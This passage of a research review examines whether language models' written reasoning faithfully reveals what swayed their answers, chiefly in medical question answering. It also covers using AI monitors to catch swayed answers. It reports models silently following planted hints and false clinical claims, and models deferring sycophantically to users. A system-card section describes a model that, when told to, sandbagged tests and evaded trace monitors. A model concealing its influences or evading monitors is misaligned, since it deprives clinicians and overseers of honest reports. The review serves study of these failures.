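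METR's main result is good evidence that a model can't easily hide complicated reasoning. It is less reassuring about medicine, where the likely influences are simple. A model needs no complicated reasoning to be swayed by a colleague's remark that "this looks like Lyme disease", and METR expects that models may agree with a user, or take someone's race or sex into account, without showing it in their steps.

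### Does leaving out the cue make the steps unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues base much of their case on tests with planted cues. Zaman and Srivastava object that these tests don't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models and three kinds of hint. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the steps did not mention it. They then tried to show in three ways that the steps were better than that figure suggests.

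The first was to apply other tests of faithfulness to the same steps. In one test, they replaced the steps with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn a single step, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the direct answer when unlearned.

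These tests show that the steps affected the answer, but not that they accurately described how the model reached it. In experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, some models' steps gradually raised confidence in a planted answer without ever mentioning the cue. Such steps would pass the test with the dots but still mislead a reader.

The second argument is that a model might mention the hint if it had more chances to explain itself. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint:

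$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where *n* is the number of responses that gave the hinted answer and *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint. For a hint from a professor, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. The other two stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference to any of the three.

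A model could reach about 90% while rarely mentioning the hint. If responses are independent, one that mentions the hint in only 13% of them has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if they were just picking out lucky responses, mentions would rise by a similar amount for every kind of hint. But luck would produce a smaller rise for the other two kinds if the models almost never mentioned them, and in the first experiment nearly all the responses to those hints failed to mention them. In any case, a doctor usually reads only one response.

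The third argument is the strongest. Let $q_h$ be the question with the hint, $s_h$ the steps that the model writes after seeing it, and *h* the hinted answer. The total effect of the hint has a direct part and an indirect part that goes through the steps:

$$\text{direct} = P(h \mid q_h, s) - P(h \mid q, s)$$

$$\text{indirect} = P(h \mid q, s_h) - P(h \mid q, s)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers gave the model the original question together with steps it had written under the hint's influence, using only steps that didn't mention the hint. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. So the steps helped determine the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. Macar and colleagues got similar results when they copied parts of traces into prompts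 without the hint.

This is a good argument against the view that the steps have no effect on the answer. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model changed its answer, because the hint affected the answer through the steps and the reader saw only the steps. Whether to call the steps "incomplete" or "unfaithful" is partly a matter of wording, as discussed earlier.

The study's scoring of which steps mentioned the hint was also unreliable. The scoring model agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but mostly because mentions were rare. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of tests using only steps that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

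### Twelve open models and three ways to score them

Until recently, most disclosure rates for reasoning models came from two or three models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, using Anthropic's six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the hints changed the answer 20% to 45% of the time on average.

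That gave 10,276 changed answers to score, after Young excluded the visual hint because it added no text that a model could mention. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. By this measure, disclosure was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs, the newer model disclosed hints more often than the older one.

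R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% Anthropic had reported. Young suggests this could be because the new hints were more explicit, the scoring was different, and the version of R1 may have changed. Anthropic's rate may also have been lower because some of its hints pointed to the right answer. A model may find that answer on a second attempt without using the hint, and the change counts as a failure to disclose.

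*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", found that 74.4% mentioned what swayed the answer. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the traces that the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, judging all the traces by itself, put the figure at 69.7%.

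The overall figures hide much larger differences between kinds of hint.

| Hint | Changed answers | Search plus panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model gave the answer before | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata lists the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The grading key expects the answer | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

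The gap for the professor's hint comes from two different definitions of disclosure. Suppose a trace begins, "The professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out myself," and then gives an argument for C. The search counts the hint as disclosed because the trace contains the word "professor". A stricter judge would not, because the trace mentions the professor's view but presents the answer as independent of it. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, the search and panel counted the hint as disclosed and Claude did not, while the reverse happened in only two.

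The choice of method changes which model looks best. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh when Claude did the scoring, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The better standard depends on what the reader already knows. For a doctor who doesn't know what else was in the prompt, any mention of a professor's opinion is a useful warning. A doctor who made the suggestion already knows about it and wants to know whether it decided the answer, so only the stricter standard helps. A disclosure rate means little without knowing how the researchers scored it, and comparing rates from different papers is risky. The same caution applies to the 25% and 39% figures, though no plausible change in scoring would raise them to 100%.

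*Lie to Me* also compared the trace with the response that follows it. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of responses. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for R1.

Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some of the gap may exist because responses contained little besides the choice. The gap matters whatever its cause, because users of most of the leading commercial models can't read the trace, so they miss any mention of the hint that appears only there, unless the summary includes it.

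### What the laboratories report now

The planted-cue test has become harder to use on new models. Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, give no disclosure rate from the test. The company says newer Claude models seldom follow the hints, which leaves too few changed answers to study. Following fewer hints is an improvement, but it doesn't show what the models would disclose when something does sway them. The company's claim also seems overstated, since newer Claude models still follow some hints, although less often when the hint is wrong.

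OpenAI reports a related measure called monitorability, roughly how well someone reading the trace can tell that the model is misbehaving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that monitorability has fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further passage saying that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths. So the decline isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

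When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. This suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's finding that the clues models fail to mention are the easy ones.

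OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging system relied on reading traces, some of the improvement could be due to Astra's traces revealing less. OpenAI says it is still investigating the decline and needs ways to audit its models without relying on the chain of thought.

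## What medical models do with misleading cues, and whether they say so

Real medical questions often come with wrong or outdated information, though rarely with a planted hint. A clinical system may use the patient's record, retrieved documents and the patient's own account to answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic error that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. In the Lyme disease example, a note might wrongly list the anaphylaxis as a reaction to doxycycline, a retrieved document might be an outdated guideline, or the patient might insist that the rash is ringworm.

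A statement can also mislead without being false. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) added misleading or false statements to the paperwork in 43 of its 48 invented cases. One type is an old finding that a system could mistake for a current one. For example, a new alert for a blood clot in the lungs might appear beside a scan from two days earlier that showed no clot. Another type is a suggestive detail, such as a fall three weeks ago in a patient with acute brain bleeding that may or may not date from the fall.

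Patients also build false assumptions into their questions. *Cancer-Myth* collected 585 such questions about cancer. No leading model it tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false assumption more than 43% of the time. The researchers designed the questions to make models fail, so models probably correct false assumptions more often in ordinary questions.

### Early tests with biased prompts

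BiasMedQA (Schmidgall et al., 2024) adds sentences to medical exam questions to imitate doctors' cognitive biases, such as the tendency to diagnose whatever a recent patient had. These sentences favour an answer without giving medical evidence for it. The models of that time are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the basic design.

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,804 multiple-choice questions from six specialties. It added seven kinds of misleading hint, each in two versions, for about 27,000 prompts including the unaltered questions. It scored models on accuracy, how often they resisted the hints, and whether their reasoning acknowledged them. More accurate models tended to do worse on the two safety measures, and none combined accuracy and safety well.

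Ji and colleagues describe reasoning as faithful when it fits both the model's response and the medical facts. The second requirement conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a true account of how a model reached a wrong answer is still faithful.

### Three commercial models and a one-line hint

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in wide public use on the same 100 MedQA questions. One experiment added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B."

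| Model | Right without a hint (%) | Right with a wrong hint (%) | Followed the wrong hint (%) | Mentioned the wrong hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

With only 100 questions, the differences in how often the models followed the hint could be due to chance, but the differences in how often they mentioned it are far too large for that. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. But it never mentioned a correct hint, so a reader who saw Claude mention the hint would have had good reason to distrust the answer.

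The counts of zero may have missed some disclosures. Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions with software that looked for set phrases and excluded text in which a word such as "although" or "despite" came before "hint". The software would have missed "Although the findings fit A, the hint points to B", which is an honest disclosure. The researchers found no mistakes in a sample they checked by hand, but they treat their figures as minimum estimates.

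The researchers also scored the models' short explanations, not their reasoning traces. The prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by the letter of the answer. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason in a hidden trace first, and they may have mentioned the hint there. Claude probably wrote no trace, because the researchers limited its output to 300 tokens, so its explanation was probably the only reasoning it wrote. That could account for part of the gap between Claude and the other two.

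A second experiment used the kind of pattern that had misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023. Each prompt began with three solved questions whose answer was always B. When the right answer to the test question wasn't B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Gemini did better when the pattern pointed to a wrong answer (97% right) than when it pointed to the right one (80%), the opposite of what following the pattern would produce. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had almost no influence to disclose.

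Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or that MedQA may be too easy for the pattern to matter. But the models abandoned most of their correct answers in the hint experiment, which used the same easy questions, so easy questions alone don't protect a model from an explicit cue.

### The redaction test

In the remaining experiment with exam questions, the models listed up to five reasoning steps and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers then replaced one phrase at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. About 10% of these redactions changed the answer, so the researchers concluded that the answers often did not depend on the steps.

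However, the experiment removed facts from the question and left the model free to write new steps, so it measures how much the answer depends on any one fact. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the paper's example, the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from a question about a baby. A careful doctor would still give the same answer, because the next sentence says that the baby has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections.

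Afolabi and colleagues also report that redaction helped more often than it hurt. For ChatGPT-5, redaction turned a right answer wrong 5% of the time (the damage rate) and a wrong answer right 31% of the time (the rescue rate). But the model had answered 92 questions correctly and only eight incorrectly, so one redaction per question would, on average, turn about 4.6 right answers wrong and about 2.5 wrong answers right.

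| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong at first | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 4.6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 9.5 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 8.0 | 11 | 2.4 |

So redaction hurt all three models more than it helped them. The paper reports Claude's drop in accuracy as one point in the text but eight in a table. A loss of 9.5 right answers and a gain of 2.0 fits the table better. Some of the wrong answers that became right may have changed by chance.

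### False claims that sound like medicine

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used false claims that sound more like medicine than "the correct answer is B", which is unlikely to appear in a hospital record. They took 10,932 questions from five collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a false claim supporting each wrong option.

The claims distort medicine in five ways. Some add a made-up exception, such as a reason not to give the standard drug, and some shift a numerical threshold. Others reverse a relationship, reinterpret a clue or draw attention to an irrelevant detail. Each claim is presented as a plain statement, as the patient's belief, or as coming from an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note.

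The main measure looks only at questions that the model could answer without the claim:

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{\text{questions right without the claim and wrong with it}}{\text{questions right without the claim}}$$

Across 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, a single false claim reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. In most of these failures, the model switched to the option the claim supported, which happened on 45.4% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

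Zhou and colleagues also gave the model one claim for every option, including a true one for the right answer. Accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any claims, but attack success was still 18.7%. Much of that 18.7% could be ordinary inconsistency. When Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a small open model the same questions repeatedly with no cue, 20.5% of its right answers became wrong on another attempt. Only 5.2% changed to the option that a false claim would have supported, so inconsistency explains little of the 45.4%.

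A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions. In 84.3% of cases, their ratings indicated that the original answer was still correct after the claim was added. About one question in six may therefore be unsound, too few to explain a fall of 33 points.

The panel also judged how much harm the models' answers might do. In 34 of 89 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. The sample seems to overrepresent failures, because the answers were wrong in 75 of the 89 cases (84%), a higher error rate than even Gemini 3.1 Pro had on the full benchmark with a single false claim. The 38.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often misled models endanger patients.

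### Is it wrong to believe the question?

Exam candidates normally accept the information in a question. If a question includes the claim that a new guideline has lowered a threshold, a model that can't look up the guideline has some reason to accept the claim, since guidelines do change. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues note in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* that in medicine we may generally want models to stick to the information they are given. A model that rejected every unfamiliar statement would be useless with new research or an unusual patient.

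Attack success alone is therefore a poor measure of bad reasoning. A doctor who had read the same false guideline might make the same mistake, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test doctors on the questions. Still, a patient would suffer the same harm whether or not the mistake was understandable. An answer that rests on an unchecked claim should at least make that clear, so that someone can check the claim.

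### Does more reasoning help a model resist?

Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Accuracy without a claim (%) | Attack success, one false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None → medium | 74.9 → 81.3 | 39.6 → 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low → medium | not given here | 42.6 → 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low → high | 83.1 → 83.5 | 61.7 → 65.0 |
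| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal → medium | 71.0 → 77.6 | 37.5 → 54.0 |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly harder to mislead and made both Gemini models easier to mislead. Flash-Lite answered more questions correctly with medium reasoning, so it had more right answers to lose, and the additional ones may have been easier to overturn. But even if it had lost all of them, attack success would have risen only to about 43%, so the extra reasoning must also have made it more likely to accept false claims on questions it could already answer.

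Perhaps Flash-Lite used the extra text to work out what would follow if the claim were true. Whatever the reason, a clinic that turned up the reasoning setting because it raised exam scores could end up with a model that is more easily misled by a bad note.

### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 MedMisBench questions to compare hints with no medical content, like those Afolabi and colleagues used, with claims that had plenty of it, like those Zhou and colleagues used. They added the benchmark's false claim to some prompts and a bare assertion that the same wrong option was correct to others. If the false claim came from a guideline, the assertion was that "the clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B."

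They tested R1-14B (a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces), GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI), and GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that the cue supported.

| Model | No cue (%) | Fabricated evidence (%) | Bare assertion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 |

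All three models followed the assertion more often than the evidence, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that a strong model can check a false medical claim against what it knows, whereas an assertion contains nothing to check. Another is that the models took the assertion for an answer key, since a real guideline would never mention option B. The experiment didn't test a remark such as a colleague saying "this looks like Lyme disease", which might have a weaker effect.

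The wording of the prompt also matters. Zhou and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 36.1% for GPT-5.4 at medium effort, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found only 19.3% with the same kind of false claim. The second study left out two of the five collections, which are too small to explain most of the difference, and used different instructions, including a request to think step by step. These percentages are therefore better for comparing cues within one study than for predicting how often a model will make mistakes in a clinic.

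### What the trace and the response mention

To measure whether models disclosed the cue, Linzmayer and Elhadad used a narrower set of 1,153 questions in which the cue had no stated source and the fabricated evidence was a reinterpretation of a clue in the case. They had GPT-4.1 judge whether each text mentioned the cue. A person independently labelled 100 of the texts and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 97.

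Depending on the model and the kind of cue, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 7% to 90% of responses. These figures include cases where the model resisted the cue. The paper's counts also let readers look only at answers that followed a cue, with both kinds of cue combined.

| Model | Answers that followed a cue | Trace left it out | Response left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 1,779 | 208 (12%) | 743 (42%) |
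| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,401 | 29 (2%) | 863 (62%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 976 | Trace hidden | 628 (64%) |

Young found a similar gap between traces and responses on general questions, but the prompt may have kept those responses short. Here the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and specified only the last line, so the instructions are less likely to explain the gap. A doctor who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's response would miss hundreds of influences that its trace mentions. GPT-5.4's trace may mention just as many, but only OpenAI can read it in full.

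The assertion changed more answers than the fabricated evidence did, but the responses mentioned it far less often. Based on the paper's counts, when GPT-5.4 followed a cue, its response mentioned that cue about 95% of the time for the fabricated evidence but only about 17% of the time for the assertion. The figures were about 83% and 10% for GPT-OSS-120B, and about 99% and 22% for R1-14B.

Part of this difference comes from what counted as a mention. The text had to refer to an assertion itself, but for fabricated evidence it only had to repeat the claim, even if the model presented it as its own medical knowledge. Suppose a false note says that doxycycline doesn't work in the first week of Lyme disease. A response that states this as fact and recommends something else would count as disclosing the cue, although it doesn't reveal where the claim came from. A specialist might recognise the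 error, but a patient probably wouldn't.

The 81% to 98% range for traces also cannot be compared with Anthropic's much lower disclosure rates, because it includes answers that resisted the cue and counts traces that repeat the cue without attribution.

When a response doesn't mention a cue, the chance that the model followed it also depends on the cue. GPT-5.4 had followed the fabricated evidence in only 2% of the responses that didn't mention it, compared with 61% for the assertion. A doctor who doesn't know what was in the prompt can't tell which case applies.

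### When the influence enters the reasoning

Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined traces in which the model followed a cue without mentioning it. They chose 40 from R1-14B, 20 for each kind of cue, and used Macar and colleagues' method of copying increasingly long opening sections of a trace into a prompt without the cue.

The copied text was usually enough to bring back the false answer, as it had been on general questions. The chance of that answer typically reached 50% when the model was 35% of the way through the trace with fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion.

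This suggests that false evidence changes how the model interprets the case, while a bare assertion mainly affects its conclusion. In the Lyme disease question, a false claim about doxycycline might affect the whole discussion of treatment. If the prompt only asserts that the answer is ciprofloxacin, the model might discuss the case normally and then shift towards that drug in the last few sentences.

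But the researchers didn't cut up comparable traces written without a cue as a control. Even in ordinary traces, the answer often becomes more predictable as the model approaches its conclusion, so the experiment can't show whether 72% is unusually late. They acknowledge that the late rise could be ordinary late commitment to an answer.

The early rise is harder to explain that way, but some of the silent traces may have been using the false evidence fairly openly. A trace could build on that evidence and still count as silent, as long as it never restated the claim. Silent traces that followed fabricated evidence were also rare. The researchers had to sample each question ten times to find enough of them, so the 20 may not be typical.

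The researchers found a matching pattern in a second set of 40 traces, in which R1-14B resisted the cue without mentioning it. They put the beginnings of these traces into prompts that did contain the cue. The chance of the false answer fell to 50% after the first 29% of the trace when the cue was fabricated evidence, and after the first 55% when it was an assertion. This supports a difference in timing between the two cues, but it also comes from one small model and has no control.

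### Claims that come from the patient

In both studies, models gave little weight to claims attributed to the patient. In MedMisBench, these claims had an attack success rate of 18.5%, compared with 65.2% for plain statements and 69.5% for claims from an authority. In the later study, a bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's uptake by 71 points when attributed to an authority, 53 when given no source and 4 when attributed to the patient.

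The source of a claim, rather than its content, may also explain much of the difference between kinds of false claim. In MedMisBench, attack success was 20.9% for irrelevant details and 64.1% for invented exceptions. On the questions Linzmayer and Elhadad used, 787 of the 952 irrelevant details came from the patient, compared with 360 of the 1,703 invented exceptions.

A model can sensibly discount a patient's theory about a diagnosis, but it can be dangerous to do the same with their history. In the Lyme disease example, the patient might be the only person who knows about the anaphylaxis. These tests used false theories and assertions, so a low score for patient claims doesn't show that a model can tell a patient's theory from their history.

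It also doesn't show that models resist pressure from patients. In these prompts, a third party reports what the patient believes, but patients using a chatbot speak for themselves and can argue back. *Why LLMs Give In*, a study of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, tests this kind of pressure by having a user dispute the model's answer, sometimes citing a made-up journal article or guideline. *MedPRESS* (2026) reports frequent unsafe agreement in 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient pressures the model. The low correction rate in *Cancer-Myth* also suggests that models defer to patients, since those false assumptions were in the patients' own questions.

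### Does it help to warn the model?

A hospital could add a standing instruction to distrust unverified information. Zhou and colleagues tested a warning that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. On 600 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the warning reduced attack success by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 65.0% of its right answers on the full benchmark, so it would still lose more than half of them after a reduction of that size.

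Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line caution greatly reduced chatbots' errors on patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. Without the caution, the chatbots often accepted the invention and explained it at length. Invented details may be easier to detect than a false claim about a real drug, because the false claim uses familiar terms. In *MedPRESS*, which applies pressure over several turns, instructions in the prompt solved only part of the problem.

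Giving the model a way to check the claim may work better than telling it to be careful. Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web while they answered questions from HLE, a very difficult general exam. Attack success fell from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but was still 40.7% for Flash-Lite. HLE's questions are public, so the models may sometimes have found the exam answers online, which wouldn't happen with a real patient.

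Linzmayer and Elhadad also raise the concern that a warning might make models follow false information less often, but make them less likely to mention it when they do. The remaining errors would then be fewer but harder to find, so researchers who test a warning should measure disclosure as well as accuracy.

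## Whether readers can catch wrong medical answers from the written steps

A model's written steps may leave out what influenced the answer and still show that something went wrong. They might rely on a guideline that isn't in the case, or support one diagnosis and end with another. If readers can spot these problems, the steps are useful even when they aren't fully faithful. The reader may be a doctor, a patient or another model, and may see all the steps or only the response.

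### Another model as the reader

Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as a monitor to look for answers swayed by a false cue. They gave it the question without the cue, along with either the trace or the response, and it scored how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. For comparison, it also scored answers that the same models gave without the cue.

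A monitor could catch every swayed answer by flagging everything, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the clean answers. The table shows the share of swayed answers it caught at that threshold, first with general instructions and then with a list of warning signs, such as deferring to an authority that the case doesn't mention.

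| Text the monitor read | General instructions (%) | With warning signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, trace | 18 | 41 |
| R1-14B, response | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trace | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, response | 9 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11 | 19 |

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 answers, 100 of them swayed by false information. The monitor would catch 78 of the 100 by reading GPT-OSS-120B's traces. It would also flag 45 of the 900 clean answers, so 63% of its 123 flags would be right. If it read R1-14B's responses, the most revealing ones, it would catch only 32 and still flag 45 clean answers, so 42% of its flags would be right.

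If false information swayed only 10 of the 1,000 answers, the monitor would catch about 8 of them from the traces but raise about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold would work better here. With false alarms limited to 1%, the monitor still caught 65% of the swayed answers from those traces, so it would catch 6 or 7 of the 10 and raise about 10 false alarms.

Comparing 78% with 32% understates the value of a trace, because the two figures come from different models. For GPT-OSS-120B alone, the figures are 78% and 23%. But the 78% is probably too high, because the researchers drew up the list of warning signs from the same data they used to test the monitor. Without the list, the monitor caught only 46%. It also had a clean copy of the case, so it could notice when a trace cited a claim missing from that copy. In a hospital, the record the monitor reads would include the false note, which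 would look like any other fact.

Swayed traces were harder to catch when they didn't mention the cue. When scored on the warning signs, a swayed trace from GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than a clean one 95% of the time if it mentioned the cue and 77% of the time if it didn't. The 77% figure is based on only 29 traces.

The monitor also scores answers for signs of outside influence, not for mistakes. Among answers to questions without a cue, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one only 51% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The list of warning signs included a note that a medically wrong answer is not in itself a sign of influence. So this monitor would be little help in catching ordinary medical mistakes.

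### Reading DeepSeek R1's traces

To catch an ordinary mistake, a reader has to judge whether the medical reasoning is correct. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, tested R1 on 100 MedQA questions and had a clinician examine the traces behind its errors. R1 got 93 right. In most of the seven errors, it understood the case but went wrong near the end. For instance, it recognised that a clot had cut off the blood supply to a man's leg, but chose surgery without first giving heparin, which stops a clot from growing. A doctor who knows the usual order of treatment would catch this, but probably wouldn't need the written steps to do so.

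In one question, about a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile, the researchers report that the trace settled on the right answer but the response gave a different one, so a doctor who saw only the response would have had no warning. They recommend that clinicians have access to both. However, this happened only once, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers attribute the same error to fixation on the wrong diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with a trace that reached the right one.

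As in other studies, wrong answers came with longer traces, averaging 8,118 characters compared with 3,648 for right answers. The researchers suggest treating a trace under 5,000 characters as a sign of reliability. If the lengths in each group followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about 24 of the 93 right answers and about five of the seven wrong ones would exceed that limit, so more than four in five of the long traces would lead to right answers. Length might still help a doctor decide which answers to double-check, but seven errors are too few to set a threshold.

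The clinician also knew which answers were wrong, so the study shows that a doctor can explain a known error but doesn't show whether a doctor would notice one without being told.

### When experts grade the reasoning

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning quality with accuracy on a larger scale in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. They asked 12 models to answer the 500 difficult questions in their test, MedThink-Bench, step by step. Medical experts judged which steps each question required and counted how many appeared in the model's explanation.

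MedGemma-27B gave the best explanations, which included an average of 75.9% of the required steps, but it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 69.2%, although its explanations scored lower. Better explanations tended to go with right answers, with an average correlation of 0.44 between the experts' score and a right answer (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But a hospital that chose the model with the best explanations would have chosen one that got most questions wrong.

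The scoring may explain part of this mismatch. It counts only the required steps that are present, so an explanation that includes them all could still get full marks despite a critical mistake. Savage and colleagues looked for false logic instead and found a clear difference between right and wrong answers. OpenAI also hides o3's trace, so the experts could grade only the explanation in its response, which may have left out steps o3 had worked through.

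Grading took the experts about 62 hours, so the researchers also tried grading with GPT-4o mini. When it had expert-written reasoning steps for each question, its scores correlated well with the human grades (0.68 to 0.87). Without those steps, the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and it gave every model a score of 82% or more. A hospital could only use it without those steps, because nobody has written out the correct reasoning for a new patient.

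Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, also found that a model was a poor judge of reasoning. They gave R1 the records of 200 fertility patients, along with specialists' diagnosis and treatment plan for each, and asked it to write the reasoning that led to the plan. One prompt had no examples, one had five random examples with brief reasoning, and one had six detailed examples covering the main treatments.

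Two specialists, who didn't know which prompt had produced which text, rated the clinical accuracy of the reasoning at 3.85, 3.91 and 4.18 out of 5, in that order. GPT-4o rated all three between 3.96 and 3.98, so its ratings didn't show the improvement that the specialists found.

One couple needed genetic testing of their embryos, which requires injecting a sperm directly into each egg. With the first two prompts, R1's written reasoning was that ordinary IVF would do because the man's semen was normal. A fertility specialist would notice this mistake, but a general doctor might not.

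R1 had the specialists' answer from the start, so this study shows how well a model can justify a decision it didn't make. It can't show whether good reasoning accompanies right answers. The specialists gave the justifications average scores of 4.18 to 4.56 for logic and clarity. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, the justifications were plausible but could not be a faithful account of how the specialists had decided.

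### What patients trust

Patients usually know too little medicine to check an explanation. In their final experiment, Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions posted on AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The prompt asked for concise answers, so the raters saw short responses and no reasoning traces.

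| Model | Accuracy, rated by physicians | Trustworthiness, rated by lay people | Correlation of trust with accuracy | Correlation of trust with logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 3.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Physicians and lay people ranked the models in the same order, but lay people saw much less difference between them. Among answers from the same model, lay people's trust was barely related to physicians' accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5 and Claude, but it rose with physicians' ratings for logical consistency for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini. Perhaps lay people can tell whether an answer is logically consistent but not whether it is medically correct. They also found ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate.

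Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the two groups were generally aligned. On accuracy, that seems true only for Gemini.

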